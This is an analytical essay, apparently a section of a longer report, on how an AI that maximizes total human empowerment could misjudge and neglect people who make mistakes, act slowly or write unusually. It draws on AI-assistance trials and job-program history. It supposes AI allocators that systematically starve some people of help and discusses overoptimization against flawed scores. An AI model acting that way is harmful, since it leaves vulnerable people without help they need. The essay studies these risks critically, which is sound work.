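A single algorithm can't show how common this mistake is, or that its developers believed everyone had equal access to care, since they may never have considered the question. But the mistake is easy to make, and Ratti and Graves describe several other ways it could happen. Developers may prefer clean electronic records to scanned ones with many gaps, and so exclude patients from underserved areas. When a test result is missing, they may not know whether the patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored medical advice or was carefully monitoring her own condition at home.

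Finding out how much control the same help gives each person would take a lot of personal information. Lundgard describes this as a tension between sensitivity and publicity, because a measure that accounts for each person's circumstances may require intrusive data collection and be hard for outsiders to check. Measures that ignore those circumstances are easier to apply and verify, which may be part of their appeal to developers.

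Under the sum objective, correcting the assumption that everyone converts help equally well could hurt the people whom Ratti and Graves want to protect. An AI that makes this assumption, and believes that yields diminish, will give everyone an equal share. Sen observed that utilitarianism likewise recommends an equal division only by accident, when everyone has the same utility function. Once the AI learns that Cleo's yield is a hundredth of Ana's, it will move most or all of Cleo's share to Ana. The information benefits Cleo only if the AI uses it to fix her software, or if its objective gives some weight to how little power she has.

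## How the measure can misjudge what a person would gain

An AI has to estimate Cleo's yield, the number of bits she would gain from an hour of help, using a model of her behavior and a record of her past actions. Some errors in that estimate will be random, but others consistently lower the estimates for people who make mistakes, write in unusual ways, act slowly or get things done through others. The sum objective has no safeguard against this, because an AI that follows it treats an underestimated yield the same as a truly low one.

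### Menus for people who make mistakes

Goal-count power, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of goals a person could attain, depends on how reliably the AI thinks the person picks what they want. Heitzig and Potham work through a case in which an AI decides how many items, k, to put on a menu. Each item leads to a different outcome, and the person wants one of them. The AI describes the person's reliability with a number β (beta), and the chance of picking the right item is

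p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

A person with a β of zero picks at random, and one with a high β is almost always right. The person's power is log₂(k p^ζ), where ζ is the exponent that rewards reliability, and it is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ at 2 and β at 3, the best menu has 19 items. The person picks correctly 53% of the time and has about 2.4 bits. With ζ still at 2 and β at 1, the best menu has 2 items, and the person picks correctly 73% of the time but has 0.1 bits.

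Suppose Ben and Ana both have a β of 3, but the AI believes that Ben's is 1. If making a menu takes one unit of help, the AI expects 2.4 bits from making one for Ana and 0.1 from making one for Ben, so Ben looks 25 times less worth helping. Any menu it does make for Ben has two items. He picks correctly 95% of the time and has 0.86 bits, far more than the AI expected but only about a third of what he could have had. The AI would never try the 19-item menu, because it predicts that Ben would find the right item 13% of the time and end up with −1.6 bits, which is worse than having no choice.

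Below a certain reliability, the AI stops offering choices. Two items are worth more than zero bits only if 2p² is greater than 1, which means the person must pick correctly more than 71% of the time. Someone the AI believes to be right 70% of the time therefore gets a menu with one item, even though that person would have some control over a two-item menu, about 0.12 bits as measured by channel capacity.

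This cutoff comes from setting ζ at 2. With ζ at 1.5, a person with a β of 1 would get three items, worth 0.4 bits. Heitzig and Potham favor 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person whose outcomes depend entirely on chance then scores as far below zero as a person with complete control scores above it. Symmetry is a reasonable basis for choosing a scale, but it has nothing to do with how much help error-prone people should get.

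An AI can also mistake a device's faults for a person's. Suppose the man with the switch has to press it while a cursor sweeps across the screen. If the cursor moves too fast, he'll often select the wrong item, and an AI that reads these slips as poor choices will give him a low β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied seven people. They chose almost perfectly when they compared two routes through a grid, but did worse when they had to steer a route themselves with controls that the researchers had deliberately made slippery. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which would give an AI a reason to slow the cursor if it had worked out that the cursor was the problem.

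Some developers may prefer to have a language model predict what people will choose, which could produce the opposite error. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes language models as consistent, rational and driven by outcomes, unlike the people they would stand in for. An AI that used such a model to predict Ben's choices might give him 19 items when he can cope with two. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which uses language models to model individual people's decisions, treats how faithfully the models reflect human behavior as an open question.

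### Writing what a language model can predict

The coding assistant by Ellis and colleagues estimates empowerment from predictability. Their training method, Empower, assumes that programmers have little influence on what happens next while they type predictable, routine code. The assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

To train the assistant, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and have a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. The threshold was about 80% in simulations and 6.25% in a study with people. The lower threshold allows much longer completions.

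The method's connection to empowerment is loose. Ellis and colleagues consider only the programmer's next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and how much it reveals about the later text. If A is that token and S the later text, then

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S) ≤ H(A)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the programmer will type, and H(A | S) is the uncertainty that remains once the later text is known. Empower drops the second term and estimates the first from a single example, so its result is a rough upper limit on a very short-term form of empowerment.

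Empower still works well. In simulations where a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, its success rate was on average 192% higher with Empower than with a baseline assistant trained without the predictability rule. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of the text they had accepted from Empower. Empower's suggestions were also fewer and about half as long, so people may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. The study measured which assistant people liked and whose text they kept, but not how much control they gained.

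People who write in unusual ways would probably get shorter completions from such an assistant. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and the study did not test it. Suppose the assistant requires a completion's combined probability to stay above 80%. If a language model gives each token of a programmer's code a 99% chance, the completion can run to 22 tokens. If it gives each token a 95% chance, the completion stops after 4. The second programmer might be working in a rare style, naming variables in Tamil, or laying out code to suit a screen reader. These habits don't make the work less routine for the programmer, but the assistant would leave them more of it to do.

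Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) partly tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short pieces in English, some with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions leaned Western. For example, when people wrote about a favorite festival, the model often suggested Christmas. Indian participants accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%, but Indians also edited the suggestions they accepted in slightly more of their tasks. The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant.

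Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more from each suggestion. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they divided each person's writing speed, including words typed unaided, by the number of suggestions accepted, so anyone who accepted more would tend to score lower. They did limit the comparison to pieces with at most seven accepted suggestions. For an AI that allocates help, the result depends on whether it counts gains per suggestion or per essay, because Indian writers gained less per suggestion but about the same per essay.

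Unpredictable behavior can also look like control. A typist whose tremor adds stray letters is harder to predict, which raises H(A), but the stray letters don't help her. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, where they used a more careful estimate to measure AI agents' empowerment from records of their actions. In a simulated retail service desk, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smaller models issued various invalid commands and got back various error messages. Because different actions led to different messages, these models scored higher than the larger one. If an AI measured people this way, fixing a program that kept producing errors could appear to reduce the user's empowerment.

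### Slow actors and short windows

Someone who chooses among four options every ten seconds makes six choices a minute. Each choice is worth 2 bits, for a total of as much as 12 bits a minute if each choice affects something the others don't. Someone who needs a full minute for each such choice gets 2 bits. If an assistant doubles the options at every choice, the fast person gains 6 bits a minute and the slow person gains 1. An AI that looks only one minute ahead will rate the slow person's gain as a sixth of the fast person's.

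Part of this gap is real, since the slower person gets less done in a minute. But a minute is often the wrong period to measure. Suppose both people have until Friday to answer a landlord's letter, and writing the reply takes six choices with four options each. That allows 4,096 possible replies, or 12 bits. One person finishes in a minute and the other in six, but by Friday they have the same control over what the landlord reads.

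Gradual discounting can distort the measure as much as a fixed window. Heitzig and Potham's discount factor γ applies once per step, and whoever builds the model decides how long a step is. Suppose a step lasts one second and γ is 0.99. A goal that requires ten choices takes the fast person 100 seconds and the slow person 600, so its value shrinks to 0.37 for the fast person and 0.002 for the slow person. If each of them could attain any of 1,000 such goals, and one further goal is already met, the fast person has 7.1 bits of power and the slow person has less than 0.01. If a step were one choice instead of one second, they would have equal power.

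One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which concerns delay, requires that discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor leave the AI's rankings unchanged. It doesn't solve this problem, because no one else shares the slow person's delay.

Song and colleagues observed the effect of speed in AI agents browsing simulated websites. OpenAI's o3 completed tasks about as often as GPT-4o but needed more steps, so it earned a lower discounted score, and they estimated that GPT-4o had more empowerment. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the extra steps leave a person with fewer options. A delay that makes someone miss a bus does, but finishing a letter on Wednesday instead of Tuesday may not.

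### Control the AI cannot see

An assistant sees only what passes through it and perhaps a few other records. Suppose a tenant uses its advice to talk to her neighbors, who together persuade the landlord to repair the heating. If the assistant sees only her messages, it can't connect the repair to anything she did, and the advice seems to have gained her nothing. Or suppose the man with the switch asks his sister to type for him. The assistant may credit the sister with the results and conclude that she is the one worth helping.

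Song and colleagues note that their measure misses indirect influence over what others believe, decide and do. Heitzig and Potham did not study how people affect one another's power, and say that doing so will require game theory and observation of real people. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research agenda for building curious agents, predicts that measured empowerment will diverge from success at tasks when an agent sees little of its environment or when hidden causes affect what happens.

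People can also look more worth helping when the AI can't see much of what they already control. A woman who runs a business by telephone might have 1,000 options, of which the assistant can see only two. If it offers her two more, it will expect to double her options, though the additions would barely change what she can do. An AI that overlooks what people do offline will therefore underestimate their gains when they use its help offline, and overestimate their gains when it mistakes them for people with almost no options.

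### Testing each person

One remedy for a wrong β is to measure it for each person, which Ghosal and colleagues did by giving people known goals and watching how well they pursued them. Twenty responses, five for each of four goals, were enough for a useful estimate. In simulations with random mistakes, an AI using the fitted value learned what people wanted about as well as one that knew the true value, and better than one that assumed a β of 1 for everyone.

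The goals have to be known because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, β can't be identified from choices without a known reward to calibrate against. A person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly may behave just like one who cares a little and chooses carefully. A test with set goals distinguishes them, but someone who misunderstands the instructions or takes the test on a badly adjusted switch will wrongly look unreliable.

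Many human mistakes are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and fitting β to them worked no better than using the default. Fitting β helped with shortsighted people, though often much less than a correct model of their bias would have.

Ghosal and colleagues also advise developers who can't measure β accurately to guess low. That makes sense for learning what someone wants, because an AI that overrates a person's reliability will read too much into their mistakes. But the same advice could be harmful when an AI is deciding whom to help. Ben got a two-item menu and a yield of 0.1 bits because of a low guess.

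An assistant could similarly adapt to each person's writing. A language model trained on a programmer's code would predict her code better and offer longer completions. But it would need enough of her code to learn from, and her style wouldn't show what she does away from the keyboard.

### Looking further ahead

A longer horizon helps slow people most when there is a limit to what anyone needs to do. In the example of the 1,000 goals, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 gives the fast person 9.9 bits and the slow person 9.8. But if both keep making new choices worth 2 bits each, the fast person has six times as many bits after an hour, the same ratio as after a minute. Judging people by whether they can finish a task before its deadline would avoid this, although the AI would have to know which tasks matter and when they are due. Otherwise, an AI that hardly discounts will credit people with goals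 they would reach too late.

Long horizons also make estimates less certain, because each extra step multiplies the number of possible futures. *Artificial Agency Program* notes that empowerment already takes a lot of computation to estimate in complex settings and may require loose bounds. Those bounds are likely to be loosest for people whose behavior the AI has rarely seen.

### Finding out more before deciding

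Even an AI that only maximizes the sum of people's empowerment can have reason to spend some of its budget on people it understands poorly. Suppose Ana gains 1 bit per unit, while Cleo is equally likely to gain 0.2 or 1.4. Cleo's average is 0.8, so an AI that went by averages would give Ana all 10 units, for a gain of 10 bits. If it first tries one unit on Cleo, it learns how much she gains per unit. Half the time it continues with her and gains 14 bits, and half the time it returns to Ana and gains 9.2, for an average of 11.6. The trial raises the average gain whenever the budget is more than 2 units.

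This works only if the AI accounts for its own uncertainty. If it is sure that Cleo gains 0.2, it has no reason to run a trial, even if that estimate is wrong. A trial also reveals only what the AI can measure. If Cleo uses the help in conversations that the AI never hears, every new trial will seem to confirm that she gains nothing.

### Maximizing less hard

Heitzig and Potham's own safeguard is to have the AI maximize softly. Instead of always taking the action with the highest score, it chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. The probability of each action is proportional to

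2^(β_r Q)

where Q is the action's score in bits and β_r sets how strongly the AI prefers high scores. They want β_r to be finite because the AI's model may be wrong, and because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. In their 2025 paper they add that some randomness lets the AI explore and improve its model.

The case for restraint is strong when an AI compares many uncertain estimates. Suppose 100 people all have a true yield of 1 bit, and the AI's estimates have random errors of about 0.3 bits. The highest estimate will typically be around 1.75 bits. If yields are constant, a strict maximizer gives that person everything and the other 99 nothing because of noise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines cases where extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. Pushing harder for a high score then becomes useless, and in the worst cases makes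 the real outcome worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers the more hopeful result that an agent with an imperfect goal can still improve on present conditions if its capabilities are limited enough.

Soft maximization handles small errors well. With β_r at 5, the value Heitzig and Potham used in a simulation, a measured advantage of 0.1 bits gives Ana a 59% chance of the next unit and Ben 41%, which is sensible when the difference may not exist. But the misjudged menu made Ben look 2.3 bits worse than Ana, and a gap that large makes the odds against him about 2,900 to 1.

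Lowering β_r to 1 would reduce those odds to about 5 to 1, but the AI would then also choose actions it has good reason to think are poor. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes another alternative to strict maximization, a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions. If it picks among the ten people with the highest estimated yields, it is less likely to give everything to the person whose yield it has most overestimated. But it will never pick Ben if his estimated yield is outside the top ten.

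## Who gains most from help: experiments with AI and the record of public services

If the AI had tried helping Ben, it might have found that he gained as much as Ana. Researchers have run a number of trials in which they gave some people AI assistance, usually at random, and compared the results of weaker and stronger performers. The weaker performers often gained the most, which an observer might not expect, but in one large trial they ended up worse off than they would have been without the AI.

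### Trials in which weaker performers gained most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American business-software firm. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 monitored their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore. The firm introduced it gradually, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

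Managers decided who got the assistant first, and they might have favored their most promising staff. To check, the researchers used the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access, which depends less on the agent's own promise. The gains were at least as large. The researchers also considered whether weak agents had just had a bad month and would have recovered anyway. That explanation doesn't fit the raw figures, which showed productivity rising at every skill level after the assistant arrived.

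*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 5,940 customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Customers rated the service from one to five. The assistant raised the average rating by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings and lowered it by 0.28 among the fifth with the highest, although the top fifth still received better ratings than the bottom fifth.

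The loss among the best agents contradicts the assumption, made in the examples in earlier sections, that help can at worst do nothing. Taobao agents handle several chats at once. When the best agents used the assistant, they spent about 27% longer away from each chat and took 9% longer to reply in total, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. The estimate of time spent away is only weakly significant, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

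Both studies compared people a company had already hired for the same job, which leaves out most of the variation in education. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of any further degree. Everyone read a report about a business in trouble and wrote a reply to an imaginary boss, diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. A random half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

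Without the assistant, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher than the less educated group. With it, the gap fell to 0.139, too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of this size. Both groups improved a lot, the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.834. If these scores were a good measure of control, an empowerment-maximizing AI with one assistant to give away would give it to the less educated person.

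### Trials in which stronger performers gained most

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern among 640 small business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The others received a business guide, which they appear to have ignored almost completely. On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues or profits.

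The average concealed a large difference between owners. According to the later published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The second figure is less certain because results vary so much among successful businesses. If a person's control rose and fell in proportion to business performance, these changes would be about −0.15 and +0.20 bits. An AI that maximized the sum would offer the assistant only to the more successful owners. The others would avoid a loss but would get no help.

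Weaker and stronger performers sent the assistant similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and a statistical model couldn't predict an owner's group from the messages. The average user received about two dozen suggestions, but the two groups chose differently among them. In the control group, 39% of weaker performers mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker performers with the assistant. Lower prices reduce revenue unless they bring in enough new customers, so this advice could easily have hurt these owners. Stronger performers more often reported changes that suited their business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café. Otis and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs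 a separate test.

The evidence of a widening gap is weaker in education. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, taught 318 university students either game theory or Python programming in a session of about two hours. Two-thirds of them could use GPT while they studied and did an assignment, but nobody could use it in the exam. Students from higher-ranked universities, and those who started with more relevant knowledge, seemed to gain more from access to GPT, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They were close to zero in game theory and larger in Python, but only 81 students took the Python course.

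Of the 212 students with access to GPT, 75 mostly copied its answers and 38 did the assignment without it. Students with stronger backgrounds were generally more likely to try a problem first, question its answers or correct a mistake, and students who did these things scored higher in the exam. Yi and colleagues point out that students chose how to use GPT, so a difference in motivation could explain both the behavior and the scores.

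### Who has to judge the advice

Most of these results make sense if weaker performers gain when the AI supplies the expertise, and stronger performers gain when users have to judge the AI's advice themselves. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise needed to tell good AI output from bad. Checking an explanation takes knowledge, time and confidence, and the people who most need the explanation usually have the least of these. They can still use an explanation that someone else has already checked.

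The call centers fit this account well. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it gave beginners those agents' methods but was of little use to the agents themselves. In the Argentine trial, the assistant had access to the report and could write most of a good answer. Participants who asked it for a lot of help got high scores even if they spent little time on the task. In Kenya, nobody had sorted the two dozen suggestions into those that would help a particular shop and those that would harm it.

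A broader review, *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), found that novices tend to gain more when tasks are simple, and that results for complex tasks are mixed. But more than 70% of the experiments it covered used simple, well-defined tasks, so the large number of studies in which AI narrows gaps may reflect what researchers find easy to test. Many of the tasks that give people control over their lives, such as choosing a career or dealing with a landlord, are more like running a shop in Kenya than answering a support chat.

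The Kenyan result has other possible explanations. The owners had to carry out the advice in a real market with their own money, and a successful business can better afford to try something that fails. It may also have customers and suppliers who make good advice easier to follow. These are differences in conversion factors, discussed earlier, and they would matter even if every owner judged the advice equally well.

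Dang and Nguyen tested their explanation in a first-year economics course at a British university. They compared a year without AI-generated materials with a year in which students had them only in the second half of the course. These materials were podcasts, question sheets and study guides, all checked by a tutor. Across the two years, 170 students took the course. The share of second-half marks below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the change in the first half, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth.

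This result is weaker than it first appears. The average mark out of 50 rose by only 0.73 in the half with the new materials and fell by 1.61 in the other half. Students may have moved revision time from one half to the other, and the two years involved different students. No group received the same materials without the tutor's checks, so the study can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of having podcasts and practice questions.

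A 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarized in Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), provides better evidence that the design of the help matters. About a thousand high-school students practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but students who had used it scored 17% lower than the control group on a later exam without AI. The tutor that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable loss on the exam. These averages don't show whether weaker students benefited more from the hints.

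The ability to judge AI advice may also differ from general ability. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from using it, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even lost ground. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made their results more equal. An AI that used school records to guess who would benefit from its help could therefore pick the wrong people.

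If the judgment explanation is even partly right, a person's yield depends on the design of the help as well as on the person. The tutor in the economics course spent about two and a half hours producing and checking five weeks of material, or less than two minutes per student. This work resembles the repair to Cleo's software. An AI that measured yields using unchecked advice would conclude that weak students gain little from help, when a small improvement to the advice might have made them gain the most. However, the two and a half hours is one tutor's own estimate, and checking personal advice for 640 different businesses would take far longer.

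### Output, skill and control

These studies measured what people produced, earned or learned, not their empowerment, and those results may have little to do with how many outcomes people can bring about. In the Taobao trial, the clearest example, customers got quicker service and gave higher ratings, but the assistant had no significant effect on how many returned with the same problem within three days. More than a third of chats led to such a return, both before and during the trial. Ni and colleagues explain that the platform's rules determined what an agent could offer, and those rules didn't change. A customer who could get either a refund or an exchange still had the same two options with the assistant.

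The agents may not have gained much control either. Resolving 36% more problems would add about 0.44 bits if every resolved problem counted as an option. But an agent who handles more chats doesn't necessarily have more say over the work, the hours or the pay. Measuring output would make the least skilled agents look like excellent recipients of help, mainly because the help made them more useful to their employer.

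In Argentina, 64% of the final answers from people who used the assistant included a full copy of text it had written. Suppose two participants have different ideas about how to save the business, but both paste in nearly the same reply. Their scores go up, but their own ideas make almost no difference to what the boss reads. Whether the assistant empowered them then depends on which measure the AI uses. Effective empowerment, which depends on how people actually behave, could fall. But channel capacity could still rise, because each of them could have told the assistant to argue for something else.

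Help can also improve people's results without making them better at the task. After the main exercise, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone about the problem they had just analyzed. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations, than similar people who hadn't. But they scored 0.200 standard deviations below the more educated participants who had used it, so part of the gap had returned. Among participants who had asked for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task did far better on these questions than those who finished quickly, even though the two groups had written equally good answers in the main exercise. Participants chose how long to spend, so the comparison doesn't prove that effort caused the difference.

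Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied the problem by asking 124 American graduates to solve logic puzzles, putting six objects in order from a set of clues. In the middle stage, some participants could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the correct place of one object. People who asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The researchers' model, based on scores from the middle stage, also overpredicted how well those who asked would later do without help. Again, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. When the researchers compared the randomly assigned groups, people offered help for a small point deduction improved less than people offered none, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

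In some trials, though, people kept gains without the assistant. The support agents kept part of theirs when technical faults interrupted it, especially the agents who had followed its suggestions closely. Fan also describes a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. So AI help sometimes teaches people rather than just doing the work for them. Whether it teaches may matter less to someone who can count on having the assistant every day, but nobody can count on that if the AI keeps moving its help to whoever gains most.

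The trials also leave out many of the people a sum-maximizing AI would be most likely to neglect. The support agents had jobs and could already do them to some degree. Otis and colleagues recruited through Facebook advertisements, and the typical owner in their sample had a college degree. The Argentine participants needed a personal computer, which excluded somewhat more people from the less educated group. None of these experiments was designed to compare disabled people with others. They show that, among people who can already use a tool, the weaker ones often gain more from it, but they provide little evidence about the man with the switch.

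The trials also measured the effect of a fixed amount of help. A beginner might gain a great deal from the first week with an assistant and almost nothing from the tenth, so the person who gained most in a trial isn't necessarily the one who should get the next hour of help.

### Services that choose whom to help

In these trials, the researchers chose who received help by lottery or let a firm choose. Public services often have to choose among people who all want help, and governments have sometimes rewarded the services according to their results. The record of these services suggests what might happen when an AI chooses whom to help.

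From 1983, the United States funded local centers under the Job Training Partnership Act to train poor people for work. Centers could earn bonuses if enough of their trainees found jobs and earned good wages. Critics worried about cream-skimming, in which a center accepts the applicants most likely to find work and turns away the rest. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) studied admissions to the program at a center in Corpus Christi, Texas. They found that caseworkers' preference for helping the most disadvantaged applicants outweighed the incentive from the bonuses.

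Findings from one center don't necessarily apply to the whole country. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used data from a national experiment that had randomly assigned applicants to training. They found that centers responded to the standards, but the short-term results that earned bonuses were only weakly related to the long-term benefits of training, and sometimes inversely related. Choosing applicants by their likely short-term results therefore did little to raise or lower the program's overall benefit.

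The bonuses rewarded results, while the sum objective rewards gains, so the two can favor different people. Suppose training would raise Ana's chance of having a job from 80% to 85%, and Ben's from 20% to 40%. A center that wants as many employed trainees as possible will choose Ana, because she is more likely to have a job after training. An AI that maximizes the total gain will choose Ben, whose chance rises by 20 percentage points rather than 5. It would choose Ana only if it mistook her good result for the effect of its help, which is easy to do because nobody observes how the same person would have fared without help.

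The federal No Child Left Behind Act judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a set standard, and Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared the scores of Chicago pupils tested before and after each reform. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The lowest-achieving pupils showed no such improvement, and the evidence for the highest achievers was mixed. The likely reason is that teachers gave more attention to children who were close to passing, since a child who was far behind could learn a great deal without changing the school's pass rate.

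An AI that adds up bits would not have this incentive, because it would count every improvement, including one by the child who was furthest behind. It might still neglect that child if small amounts of help achieved nothing, as with Ben's eye-tracking controller, or if its developers replaced bits with a pass mark because that was easier to measure.

The closest parallel is the Work Programme, which the British government introduced in 2011 to help long-term unemployed people find work. Private contractors earned most of their fees only when someone got a job and kept it. Officials thought contractors might concentrate on the people who were easiest to place ("creaming") and give the hardest to place as little help as possible ("parking"). To discourage this, they offered more money for people who were harder to place. A contractor could earn about £13,700 for some people who had long received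 incapacity benefits, compared with about £3,800 for a young jobseeker.

The higher fees did not solve the problem. The National Audit Office (2014), in *The Work Programme*, reported that contractors planned to spend 54% less on each participant from the harder-to-help groups than they had proposed in their bids. That year, a parliamentary committee found that almost 90% of participants receiving Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work, had not moved into jobs. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, concluded that the program's design had encouraged both practices.

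The low employment rate is weak evidence of parking by itself, because people with serious health problems may struggle to find work even with generous support. The fall in planned spending is stronger evidence, but contractors who had placed fewer people than they forecast may just have had less money to spend on everyone.

A contractor compares the fee for a result with the cost of achieving it, much as an AI following the sum objective compares the bits gained with the help it gives. The fee for someone on incapacity benefits was about 3.6 times the fee for a young jobseeker. If a contractor thought the person on incapacity benefits would need ten times as much support, it would still do better by helping the young jobseeker. The fees also applied to broad groups, so a contractor could look for the people who were easiest to place within each group. An AI with detailed estimates for every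 person could do this far more precisely.

Contractors wanted to make money and could collect a fee for someone who would have found a job anyway, whereas an AI that measured gains correctly would get no credit for that. But the caseworkers in Corpus Christi had their own reason to choose people with poor prospects, which limited the effect of the bonuses. An AI that only maximizes the sum has no such reason unless its designers give it one.

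## How early advantages grow and how neglect becomes loss

Schools and job programs repeatedly choose whom to help, and an AI that allocated help would do the same. Each round of help changes what people can do with more of it. A small difference between two people can therefore grow or shrink, depending on whether getting help makes someone easier or harder to help the next time.

### When each round of help raises the next yield

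Suppose Ana would gain 1.0 bits from a unit of help and Ben would gain 0.9. The AI hands out one unit per round, and each unit raises the recipient's gain from the next one by 10%. Ana gets the first unit because she gains slightly more from it. She would then gain 1.1 bits from the second, so she gets that too, and her lead grows with every round. After ten rounds, Ana has gained 15.9 bits in total and would gain about 2.6 from another unit, while Ben has gained nothing and would still gain 0.9.

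An AI that planned all ten rounds in advance would still give every unit to Ana, because she and Ben would gain only 11.6 bits between them if they took turns.

A measurement error in the first round can also have permanent effects. Suppose Ben's true yield was 1.05 but the AI misread it as 0.9. Even if it discovers the mistake one round later, Ana's yield has already risen to 1.1, so she is now the better choice. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, a 2025 paper on college admissions, describes a similar problem. Choosing the best-qualified applicants looks fair in a single round if the college measures their qualifications perfectly, but being chosen brings lasting advantages, which makes fairness harder to judge over generations.

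If each unit instead lowers the recipient's yield by 10%, the AI soon alternates between Ana and Ben. After the first round, Ana's yield falls to 0.9, which equals Ben's. If Ben gets the next unit, his yield falls to 0.81 and Ana gets the one after that. After ten rounds, each has had five units, and Ana's yield is 0.59 and Ben's is 0.53.

Many kinds of help probably have yields that rise at first and later fall as one person receives more. Early lessons in using a tool make later ones more useful, until there is little left to learn. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) studies yields of this shape. Suppose Ana's yield rises by 10% a round for ten rounds and then falls by 10% a round. An AI that always helps whoever has the higher current yield will not help Ben until round 22. Whether he loses much by waiting depends on how long a round is and whether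 the budget lasts that long.

Some evidence suggests that people get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index report* (2026) compared newer and longer-standing users of its AI model, Claude. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often, after controls for the task, the model, the country and other factors. The company suggests that the benefits of early adoption may therefore reinforce themselves. But early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, people who got little out of Claude may have left, and Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded.

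### People who improve late

Ben's yield might start lower than Ana's but grow faster. Suppose Ana always gains 1 bit per unit, while Ben gains 0.5 from his first unit, 0.6 from his second, and so on up to a limit of 2. An AI that looks only at current yields never helps him. Over 30 rounds it produces 30 bits, but giving every unit to Ben would produce 48.

*Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2022) studies a general form of this problem as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Here the options are people. Each person's payoff rises each time they are chosen, by smaller and smaller steps, toward a ceiling the paper calls their true potential.

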